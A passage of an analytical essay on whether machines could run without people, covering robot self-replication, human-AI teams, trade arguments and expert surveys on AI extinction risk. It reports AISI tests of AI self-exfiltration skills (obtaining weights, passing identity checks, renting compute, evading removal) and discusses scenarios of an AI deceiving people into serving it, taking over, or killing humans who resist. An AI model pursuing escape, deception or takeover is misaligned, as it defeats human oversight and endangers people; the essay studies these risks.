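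Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, has since released π0.7. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts with 80% success on a two-armed industrial robot for which it had no folding data. The company says this matches the success rate of experienced human operators who tried the task for the first time on the same robot by remote control. If so, the AI wasn't the main reason for the failures, since the human operators also failed about one time in five. But π0.7 still needs people to instruct it. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* reports that its success with an air fryer rose from 5% to 95% after researchers spent half an hour improving the instructions, and that it couldn't make toast unless someone talked it through the steps.

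Robots are improving fast, and they may soon take over many more factory stations. Repairs will probably take longer to automate because every fault is a little different. A technician looking for a leak inside a cabinet faces a situation much more like the unfamiliar home than the wheel-bearing factory, so robots that fail at nearly half of ordinary household chores aren't ready to maintain a chip factory.

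### Why copying software is not enough

AI can already reproduce fairly well in one sense, by copying itself as software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests of the skills an AI would need to spread across the internet by itself. It would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), get access to computing power, copy itself there and avoid removal. The tests include passing banks' identity checks and buying time on a cloud provider's computers. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

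The AI Security Institute ran these tests in a closed environment, with simulated banks and cloud providers where possible, and tested each skill separately. To escape for real, an AI would have to use all the skills in sequence without anyone noticing. The models were good at getting money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and stay installed, and the institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world. Those models are now more than a year old, and given the Hugging Face attack, newer ones would very likely score higher.

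Even a perfect score would be almost no evidence of self-sufficiency. An AI that copies itself to a rented computer relies on the people who built the computer and those who keep it powered. A million copies would have to share the computers that already exist. A biological virus has a similar limitation, because it can multiply only by using the machinery of living cells. Software that spreads widely would be harder to shut down, which matters a great deal for loss of control, but it would stop running if the power supply failed.

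### Robots that build robots

To reproduce physically, machines would need robots that build more robots, along with the factories and power stations those robots require. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build robots since about 2001, in a factory that can reportedly run unattended for up to 30 days. But people supply the parts and materials, and nobody has shown that such a factory could run unattended for years.

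Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that this process could become self-sustaining and very fast. They expect AI to direct human workers at first, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robots and their factories could double in number about once a year, assuming that AI can do all the mental work and physical technology is no better than today's. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, but this estimate is far more speculative than the others and rests partly on comparisons with living things.

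In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar doubling time by a different method. He uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with related tables of the equipment each industry holds. He replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy must also produce, then calculates the maximum rate at which the whole system could grow.

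He estimates that an economy that could manufacture its workers could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories are of little use without extra workers. The machine economy could put nearly all its output into growth, and even if it reinvested only half, it would double every 20 months. Giving up fossil fuels would by itself lengthen the doubling time at the maximum rate to closer to two years than one.

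These rates apply to an economy that is already automated, and today's economy would take time to become so. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double after the arrival of an AI that can do all human mental work. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

His calculation assumes that such an AI could also do physical work. He argues that anything able to do every remote job, from mechanical engineering to animation, would understand space and movement well enough to control a robot. He also thinks today's hardware is good enough, because people have farmed and welded with simple hook prostheses. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* is less optimistic about hardware, because the joints in most robot hands can't move independently and robot motors are much worse than muscles. Binder is probably right that clever control can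 make up for clumsy hands in many jobs, and the T-shirt test is some evidence for this. If he's wrong about the hardest jobs, the economy might still grow quickly as long as people are alive to do them.

### What could slow the robots down

Robot production is starting from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The number of doublings it would take to reach 10 million a year is:

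log₂(10,000,000 / 16,000) ≈ 9.3

At one doubling a year, that would take until about 2034. Production of humanoid robots has recently doubled every six months, which would halve the time if it continued. But Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

They find that the scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing plants could supply enough reducers for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. New robot factories take at best six to nine months to build in China, and usually more than two years in the West. Building enough factories to make 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 staff.

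Denain and Rivière think that if demand for humanoid robots jumped at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people run everything and mostly leave out robots building robots, so their figures don't rule out a faster explosion in production later. The figures do suggest that such an explosion would begin slowly enough for people to see it happening.

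Binder also considers whether a few tasks might resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers who had lost their other jobs could all move to that task, so production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a good argument about growth, but it doesn't apply if the people are dead. An economy that is 95% automated could grow almost as fast as a fully automated one for years, then stop within months of losing the people who do the remaining 5%.

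A 1980 NASA study proposed a factory on the Moon that could copy itself, and expected it to make 90% to 96% of its own parts. Earth would supply the rest, including the electronics. Binder's tables are in dollars, so they can't show how hard it would be to close such a gap. Mirrors for chip-making machines, for example, are a tiny part of the economy's spending, but advanced chips can't be made without them.

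No known law of physics prevents machines from taking over the jobs that still need people. Human workers are physical systems that can do all of these jobs, so a machine that can do them must also be possible. Most of the steps are of a kind that engineers understand, and they could test them one at a time while people were still around to correct mistakes. But it would be very hard to know whether any task still needed people until someone tried running the whole system without them.

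### Whether control or self-sufficiency comes first

An AI that took control before machines could maintain themselves would have to keep at least some people alive, including miners, electricians and chip engineers. It could pay, deceive or threaten them. They would have some power over it, but only if enough of them realised they could refuse to work and trusted one another. The AI would rule over people, at least until it had used its workers to build their replacements. A disaster that killed everybody during this period would end the machines too. Garrett thinks a war could destroy both biological and artificial civilisation.

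People could build a self-sufficient robot economy while still in charge of it, perhaps just because it was profitable. Machines could then keep running without people, so people would no longer be protected by being necessary. If people later lost control, the result could be a machine-only world without any further advance in robotics. Soares also sees self-sufficiency as the turning point, according to Proto Thema's *Μπορεί η Tεχνητή Nοημοσύνη να αφανίσει την ανθρωπότητα;*, which quotes him as saying that robots able to build the infrastructure for more robots would be a new mechanical form of life. Today's robots are far from able to do this, according to the article.

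People could try to delay the point at which machines can run without them by reserving some essential step for humans, such as maintaining chip-printing machines. This would sacrifice little compared with halting AI altogether. But the first company or country to automate the step would gain an advantage, and an AI might learn to do the work by watching people do it.

After the last person died, the machines would have until their existing equipment wore out to become fully self-sufficient. If a plague killed everyone in 2027, they would almost certainly collapse, because all that remained would be millions of factory arms fixed to the floor, some tens of thousands of humanoids that often can't make a bed, and a stock of chips that would shrink every year with nobody to replace them. If the same plague came after ten years of the growth Binder describes, the machines might have enough robots,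 spare parts and working fabs to learn the last few jobs in time.

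## Whether people would stay useful to machines or be kept by them

Machines that had learned to run without people might still run better with them. Complementarity means that people and machines do better together than either does alone. If it lasted, a network that got rid of its people would fall behind one that kept them, so the networked hybrid could last too. If it didn't, people would need the machines to have some other reason to keep them, and the hybrid would be a stage on the way to machine rule or a machine-only planet.

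### Experiments on teams of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in which people did a task with and without an AI's help. It expresses each result as an effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64, a fairly large effect, but scored 0.23 below whichever partner did better alone.

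The average combines two opposite patterns. Adding the AI improved people's performance by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but adding people worsened the AI's performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they got only 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, still worse than the AI alone.

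In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that someone who is good at telling birds apart can also tell when the AI has misidentified one, while someone who can barely spot a fake review overrules the AI when it is right. This is only a hypothesis, but if it's correct, people will make the results worse on more and more tasks as AI improves.

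Newer experiments use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse these experiments, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams outscored people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. That shortfall is bigger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so teams haven't clearly got worse.

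The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so the exact figures could be wrong. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which take a long time to publish, so the results provide little evidence about the newest models.

Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task instead of both answering the same question, though only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided the task this way in advance. People who are worse than the AI can do a lot of damage when they check its answers, but not when they do only the parts they are better at. So the averages may understate what a well-organised team could do. Dividing the task works only while people are still better at some part of it.

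### Human-computer chess

In chess, people stayed useful to computers for a time after computers began to beat them. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he introduced a form of chess in which each player consults a computer. Eight online "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 were open to people, computers and teams of both. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that the human-computer teams, known as centaurs, consistently came first, although the programs could already beat the best humans. The first winners were two American amateurs who knew a lot about chess software.

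The teams' advantage may have been small. The University at Buffalo paper *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a stronger program from 2013 to judge the moves that teams and computers made in those years. Teams gave 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's choices, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

People went on contributing for longer in correspondence chess, where players may use computers and think about a move for days. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a position in which a 2014 book and the programs of the time recommended castling, which leads to a draw. Edwards instead found a rook move that led to an ending he could win, but which was too far ahead for the programs to judge. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian champion with another idea that both people and machines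 had missed.

Then programs that judge positions with neural networks became widely available. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), Edwards won the correspondence chess world championship that ended in 2022 with 14 draws and two wins. He won one game because his opponent recorded the wrong move and the other against someone who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Only one of the other 120 games in the final ended in a normal win. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) counted 55 draws in the next final as of November 2023. Another member wouldn't have been surprised if the only win came from somebody copying a move wrongly.

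In faster chess games, human help had stopped giving computers an advantage earlier. A program playing alone won a big freestyle tournament in 2017, and the best human-computer team came third.

The large number of draws doesn't prove that people had nothing to add. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so once the programs are nearly perfect, there's little room for anyone to improve on them. Most work has no such limit, since a medicine or a bridge can nearly always be improved.

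For a while, people were still useful for choosing between chess programs that disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that software now does this too. Researchers combined up to ten systems, starting with DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, so that if one got stuck, another could take over. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested how hard it is to decide which partner to trust. They paired Leela, a program that learned chess only by playing itself, with Maia, which imitates strong amateur humans. Whenever the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, picked one of their moves. With a draw counting as half a win, Maia scored 40% alone against a standard opponent, and a roughly equal version of Leela scored 35%. A manager expert at chess raised the pair's score to 50% at best. A manager that had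 never been taught the rules and had learned only which partner to trust in which position reached 54%. An ideal manager that could simulate the rest of the game reached 80%.

As Maia was paired with stronger and stronger partners, the benefit of having it on the team shrank, and in the two most unequal pairs it disappeared completely for both realistic managers. The ideal manager still gained a lot, so the weaker, human-like player had good moves to offer, but neither realistic manager could tell which ones they were. No real manager could do as well as the ideal one, which knew how the opponent would reply. Still, people might keep some insights that machines lack and be of no use, because finding those insights takes more effort than they are worth.

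*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern, who said that useful human-computer teams lasted barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. Gwern complained that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had used these teams to reassure people about their jobs. One reader objected that board games have few options and hide nothing from the players, so we can't learn much about other work from them. Gwern replied that Kasparov and Cowen should then not have generalised from chess either. The reader's objection is a good reason not to expect every partnership to end within ten years, but chess does show that a valuable partnership can end.

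Human players still make a living. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, gives the program Stockfish a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, probably the best human player ever. The standard formula for a player's expected score against someone rated D points higher is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With a rating gap of 800 points, Carlsen could expect about one point from 100 games against a chess program, though this estimate is rough because ratings for programs and people aren't strictly on the same scale. He has a career because people like watching people play. This preference will keep protecting some human jobs, but only as long as humans have money to spend.

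### AI research in 2026

AI research is a harder test than chess because it has no fixed rules and nobody knows in advance what a good result looks like. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Claude still works under human supervision when it leads. Help Net Security reported the same month that people at OpenAI had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully.

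Both companies reported their own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. AI companies have an interest in making their AI look capable, so OpenAI's less flattering figure is a little easier to believe. That figure also leaves out the tasks that agents failed, which presumably needed people even more.

The two figures measure different things, but both fit a partnership like freestyle chess in 2005, in which machines do much of the work and people still improve it. Six months of data is too little to tell how long this will last. The rise from under 1% to 26% is fast, but the tasks AI takes over first are probably the easiest.

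OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities. People could keep this job even if machines were better at it, just as a restaurant owner can choose the menu without being the best cook. But owners keep that power because the law and their staff recognise it. Somebody who sets priorities controls the machines, which is different from being useful to them, and people would lose the job as soon as they lost control.

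### The argument from trade

Someone who is worse than a machine at everything could still be worth paying. Economists call the reason comparative advantage, and it goes back to David Ricardo in 1817. Suppose a machine and a person can each spend a day making meals or repairing equipment:

| | Meals in a day | Repairs in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 |
| Person | 3 | 1 |

The machine is 100 times better than the person at repairs and more than 300 times better at meals. In the time it takes to do one repair, it could make 10 meals. Both gain if the machine gives the person five meals for a repair. The machine spends half as long making the meals as it would doing the repair, and the person gets five meals for a day's work instead of the three they could have made.

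This is correct, and it explains why a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one. But the calculation assumes that the person is there and has enough to live on. Suppose the land the person lives on could instead hold solar panels that would power a second machine for a fifth of each day, long enough for it to do 20 repairs. By trading with the person, the first machine gets one repair, which it must pay for. For the machine, trading with the person is better than ignoring them but far worse than replacing them. On this argument, people are safe only if their work is worth more than anything machines could produce with the same land and energy.

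In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives two cases in which trade didn't protect the weaker side. European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land was often worth more to the settlers than the trade. Horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but their work was sometimes worth less than their hay. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1920 and about three million by 1960. There are more horses today than in 1960, mostly because people enjoy riding them.

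People might struggle to be useful enough to machines to justify the land that feeds them. Farms and pasture cover about 48 million square kilometres, or roughly 0.6 hectares per person. That much land receives about a million watts of sunlight, averaged over day and night, but the person it feeds needs only about 100 watts of food. Solar panels on half the plot could supply around 100,000 watts of electricity, enough to run and cool perhaps 50 of today's most powerful AI chips, so a person would have to be more useful to the machines than those chips.

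Machines wouldn't need to start with farmland, though, because deserts are sunnier and mostly empty, and the oceans are even bigger. While machines have other places to expand into, they lose little by leaving farms to people, and even a small amount of human work could make up for that loss. The argument from trade fails when the good empty places run out, or when machines can do the work so cheaply that hiring a person isn't worth the price of a meal.

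People who owned the land could also live on rent from the machines, but then property law would be protecting them, not their usefulness.

### Stock's claim that people are too useful to discard

Gregory Stock is more cheerful about people being useful to machines. In a Live Science extract from his 2026 book, he imagines that an AI of middling intelligence would avoid fighting humanity, because people have nuclear weapons and might do some damage. It would instead trick them into serving it while they believed it was serving them. It would get them to build power stations and chip factories, dig up rare earths (work too messy for robots), and carry phones that record them. Stock points out that people are cheap and already do all this, often working late into the night.

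This is mostly right as a description of 2026. Machines can't yet mine, build or repair what they need without people. Companies provide the data centres that AI runs on, though they do it to make money rather than to serve AI.

Stock adds that AI has no reason to compete with us for the Earth, because it works best in a cold vacuum and poorly around water, so space would suit it better. This is too simple, because a computer in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it, while on Earth air and water can carry the heat away, which is why many data centres use a lot of water. The Earth also has the mines, factories and power lines that machines would need. They might eventually move most of their activity into space, but they would first have to build the rockets on Earth.

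He also describes how an AI could get rid of people if it grew tired of them. It would wait 100 years while people and machines together automated transport, put power generators everywhere, and mass-produced robots to run the factories. People would train those robots to do everything humans do. Then the AI would switch itself off without warning, and the world would go dark.

Stock doesn't believe this will happen, and he offers it to show how strange an AI's reasons would have to be. But the story undermines his own argument. Before it begins, people are too useful to discard. A century later they have taught robots to do all their jobs, so they are no longer useful, and nobody had to be hostile for that to happen. (Switching off would also be a poor way to kill everyone, because people who grow their own food without machines could carry on.)

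Stock mentions that people could serve as insurance against an unexpected crisis. This might be the way they would stay useful longest. A solar storm or a computer virus that disabled every machine at once would leave people unharmed, and they could restart the power stations. But a few thousand trained technicians and their families might be enough for that. Usefulness protects only the people who are needed, and only while they are needed, so an AI would need a different reason to keep eight billion people.

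### What it would cost to keep everyone

Machines might keep people simply because doing so would take so little energy. Eight billion people at 100 watts each need 800 billion watts of food energy, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the roughly 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight the Earth receives.

That comparison leaves out most of the resources needed to support people. Crops and livestock turn very little sunlight into food, and farms and pasture now cover almost a tenth of the Earth's surface. Machines might find a way to make food on much less land, but they would have to devote effort to it.

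People also need a climate they can live in, and preserving one might limit the machines more than setting aside farmland would. Nearly all energy used ends up as heat, and the world now uses about 20 trillion watts. Suppose a robot economy doubled that every year using nuclear power, in line with Binder's estimate of how fast such an economy could grow. After ten years it would give off about 40 watts of heat for every square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly ten times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. To keep people alive, the machines would have to stop growing on Earth well before then, or move their industry into space earlier than they otherwise would.

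Machines would have to give up far less to keep people alive once the machines had moved off Earth. Yudkowsky considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors to catch all its light. Leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth would mean giving up less than half a billionth of that light.

At first, people would be useful to machines because machines couldn't maintain themselves. At the end, when machines had the whole solar system, keeping people would take very little of their resources. The dangerous time would be in between, when machines no longer needed people but were still growing on the same planet.

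### Whether a low price is enough

Yudkowsky denies that even half a billionth would be safe. Bernard Arnault, one of the richest men in the world, had about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote. The same fraction of his fortune is $77. Arnault can afford to send a stranger that much, but he won't unless he wants to. If he gave his fortune away at random, $77 at a time, he could pay for about 2.2 billion things, but there are so many possible things to pay for that any particular one would almost certainly get nothing.

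People can't easily earn the $77 either. In Yudkowsky's comparison, Arnault might like a biscuit very much, but he won't pay $77 for it if he can buy one more cheaply elsewhere. Soares goes further in *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that a sufficiently advanced AI could take a person apart and use the material to make a better trading partner, or a machine that didn't ask for payment.

Both are right that an AI wouldn't have a reason to preserve humanity just because doing so would take few resources. But they are describing an AI that doesn't care about people at all, and Yudkowsky himself says that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity could easily spare the resources.

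In a reply to Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that sparing humans would take so few resources that anyone predicting an AI would kill them all has to show it would be completely indifferent to them. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth liveable might slow its expansion by about a month. Even a faint preference about what happens to humans would outweigh gains that small. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people happily spend far more on things that matter to them only slightly, such as respecting gods they're fairly sure don't exist. Christiano thinks training gives an AI a messy collection of preferences, so he can't see how anyone could be confident that none of them would favour the civilisation that made it.

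Soares still thinks that developers couldn't reliably instil even a little concern for people in an AI, and he doubts that people would enjoy the result if they did. Humans who care about nature might want to preserve a forest but also to stop its animals from suffering, and ending the suffering would turn it into a different forest. Similarly, an AI that was slightly fond of something like humans might replace us with an improved version.

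Christiano has the better argument that an AI would care about people at least slightly. It would be odd for an AI that learned from human writing, and that people then spent years correcting, to have no preference about them at all. Soares is more convincing on how much this would help people, because a preference can also work against them. Christiano himself mentions an AI that wants to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, and a slight wish to do that would outweigh an even slighter wish to keep people.

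How much the machines would lose by sparing people also depends on whether they have rivals. A month's delay is trivial for a single AI that faces no threats. If two AIs are fighting, a few days could decide who wins, and the one that stopped to protect farmland might lose everything. Christiano thinks this is the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover. He also worries about an early, fairly weak AI that kills people because it has no safer way to stop them from resisting. For these reasons, he still thought a takeover would have something like a 50% chance of killing billions of people, though he considered it less likely that they would die because an indifferent AI wanted their resources.

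An AI could guard people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, according to another reply to Soares. Even several AI police officers per person would use little energy compared with the energy in that person's food. People guarded this way would be alive but would no longer help run the planet, so this would be machine rule rather than a hybrid.

Machines might also keep very few people. An AI that cared slightly about humanity, but not about each human, could be satisfied with a reserve of 5,000 people. At today's rates of land use per person, feeding them would take about 30 square kilometres.

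## What forecasts and expert surveys say

AI Impacts, a research project in California, has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. Since 2022 the survey has asked how likely progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers therefore combine the machine-only outcome with the worst kinds of machine rule and collapse, so a reserve of 5,000 people living under machines could count as the same outcome as a planet with no people left.

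AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says the wording is deliberate because the project is interested in any future that would effectively be the end of humanity. It says the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, but that there is "some evidence that the fraction is low", because some respondents wrote comments about other disasters.

### The surveys of 2023 and 2024

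In autumn 2023, AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. It randomly assigned each person one of three versions of a question about the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results for the general version, which had no deadline. The 1,321 answers had a median (the middle answer) of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is higher because a minority gave very high figures. The median was 10% for the version that asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for the version that asked about the next 100 years.

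These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. No individual contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version of the question. But the groups were random and had hundreds of members, so the wording probably explains the gap between the medians.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

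Opinion changed less than the doubled median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general question already did. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

These researchers also worried more about some other risks than about extinction. Portfolio reports that 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can consistently give a disaster a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about something else, but a 10% chance of everyone dying is so large that some of these answers may be quick guesses rather than settled beliefs.

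### Superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asked about extinction more precisely in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 (Karger et al., 2023, *Forecasting Existential Risks*). The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about politics and economics. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. This would include a future in which the only survivors lived in a small enough reserve, but not other kinds of human disempowerment.

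The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Both groups therefore thought that such a catastrophe would probably leave survivors.

The institute wanted to know whether the two groups would agree after hearing each other's reasons. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, then joined mixed teams, and they could win money for persuading others. After months, few had changed their minds. Superforecasters wanted very strong evidence before departing from the historical record, in which nothing has wiped out humanity. Some also suspected that people who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Experts could reply that the historical record is a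 weak guide because it contains no machines smarter than people.

In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. All 22 spent eight weeks on the question, which this time was about existential catastrophe by 2100, including a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20% and the sceptics with 0.12%. Koçak and colleagues think this kind of adversarial collaboration supports their finding that the dispute isn't mainly about morals.

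The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The worried group gave about a 40% chance, and the sceptics about 30%, that AI would lead to extinction or some other severe and lasting harm to humanity within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when things would go wrong. The timing matters a great deal for decisions made this decade, but less for the question of whether machines will eventually replace people.

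The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the highlights of a round held in May and June 2026. These include the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI, again defined as the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years, but no figure for extinction. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

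These figures set an upper limit on the probability of extinction. Extinction always includes a five-year period in which more than 10% of people die, because the last people on Earth have to die at some point. An expert who gives AI a 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100 can't consistently give it a higher chance of causing extinction by then, and would probably give it a much lower one.

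| Who answered, and when | What AI would have to cause | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or disempowerment as permanent and severe | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | None | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people dead within five years | 2100 | 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid progress |

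Forecasts can be more alarming when less severe outcomes count as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, as one example of a catastrophe. Its panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks from AI more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years.

### Figures from individuals

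Most figures reported in newspapers are personal judgements. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying "nobody knows how to estimate it". Evan Hubinger gave more than 10% for the same period. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

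Others give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no date. It adds that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Such conditions and deadlines are easily lost when people repeat the figures. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

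Lists of such figures also mix different outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people define "doom" in different ways. Its 46% figure for Paul Christiano is his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans would die in that period at 20%, which includes outcomes where some people survive.

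Results also depend on who is asked. Irving and Nanda gave their figures in video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and that they aren't representative. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, attendees' mean answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend, so they were probably already more worried than most people.

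Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than for human experts. This is poor evidence that 10% is right, because the models learned from human writing that includes plenty of discussion of these surveys, and they may just be repeating a familiar number.

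### From extinction to a machine-only planet

None of these surveys asked whether machines would keep running after people died out. A forecast for the machine-only outcome therefore needs a second number that nobody has collected:

P(machine-only through AI) = P(AI causes extinction) × P(machines persist, given that extinction)

The table below uses three published figures for the first probability. For the second, it uses two invented figures, 10% for someone who thinks machines would almost certainly break down and 90% for someone who thinks they would almost certainly manage.

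| Chance that AI causes extinction | If machines have a 10% chance of persisting | If machines have a 90% chance of persisting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster, by 2100) | 0.04% | 0.34% |
| 10% (Hinton, within a decade) | 1% | 9% |
| 50% (Irving, no deadline) | 5% | 45% |

The highest answer is almost 1,200 times the lowest. Most of that spread comes from disagreement about extinction, where the figures differ by a factor of about 130. The invented figures differ by a factor of nine, so forecasters would still disagree widely even if engineers could say exactly how long robots would last without people.

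Some combinations in the table are more reasonable than others, because the second probability depends partly on how and when people die. Hinton's ten-year deadline, for example, makes the 10% column more plausible. A forecaster may also need to average over different kinds of extinction. As an invented example, suppose half the chance of extinction comes from accidents and wars, after which machines persist 5% of the time, and half from an AI that has prepared to do without people, after which machines persist 90% of the time. The overall chance that machines persist after human extinction is then 47.5%.

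The AI Impacts median of 10% covers both extinction and disempowerment, so it has to be multiplied by extinction's share before it goes into the formula. That share is unknown. If it were half, and machines had an even chance of persisting, the result would be 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%. If it were a tenth, with the same chance of persisting, the result would be 0.5%.

The formula leaves out extinction from other causes, which could add a little to its result. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% from all causes and 0.38% from AI.

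None of these surveys asked for the probability of a hybrid future either. Schneider's date for a global brain and Kurzweil's for the singularity are individual predictions, not survey results. The figures for extinction may even include some hybrid futures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction strictly, as having no living members of *Homo sapiens*. Under that definition, someone who expects everyone to upload happily should report a high chance of extinction through AI, even though they are predicting a merged hybrid that they would welcome.

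### How much weight the numbers can bear

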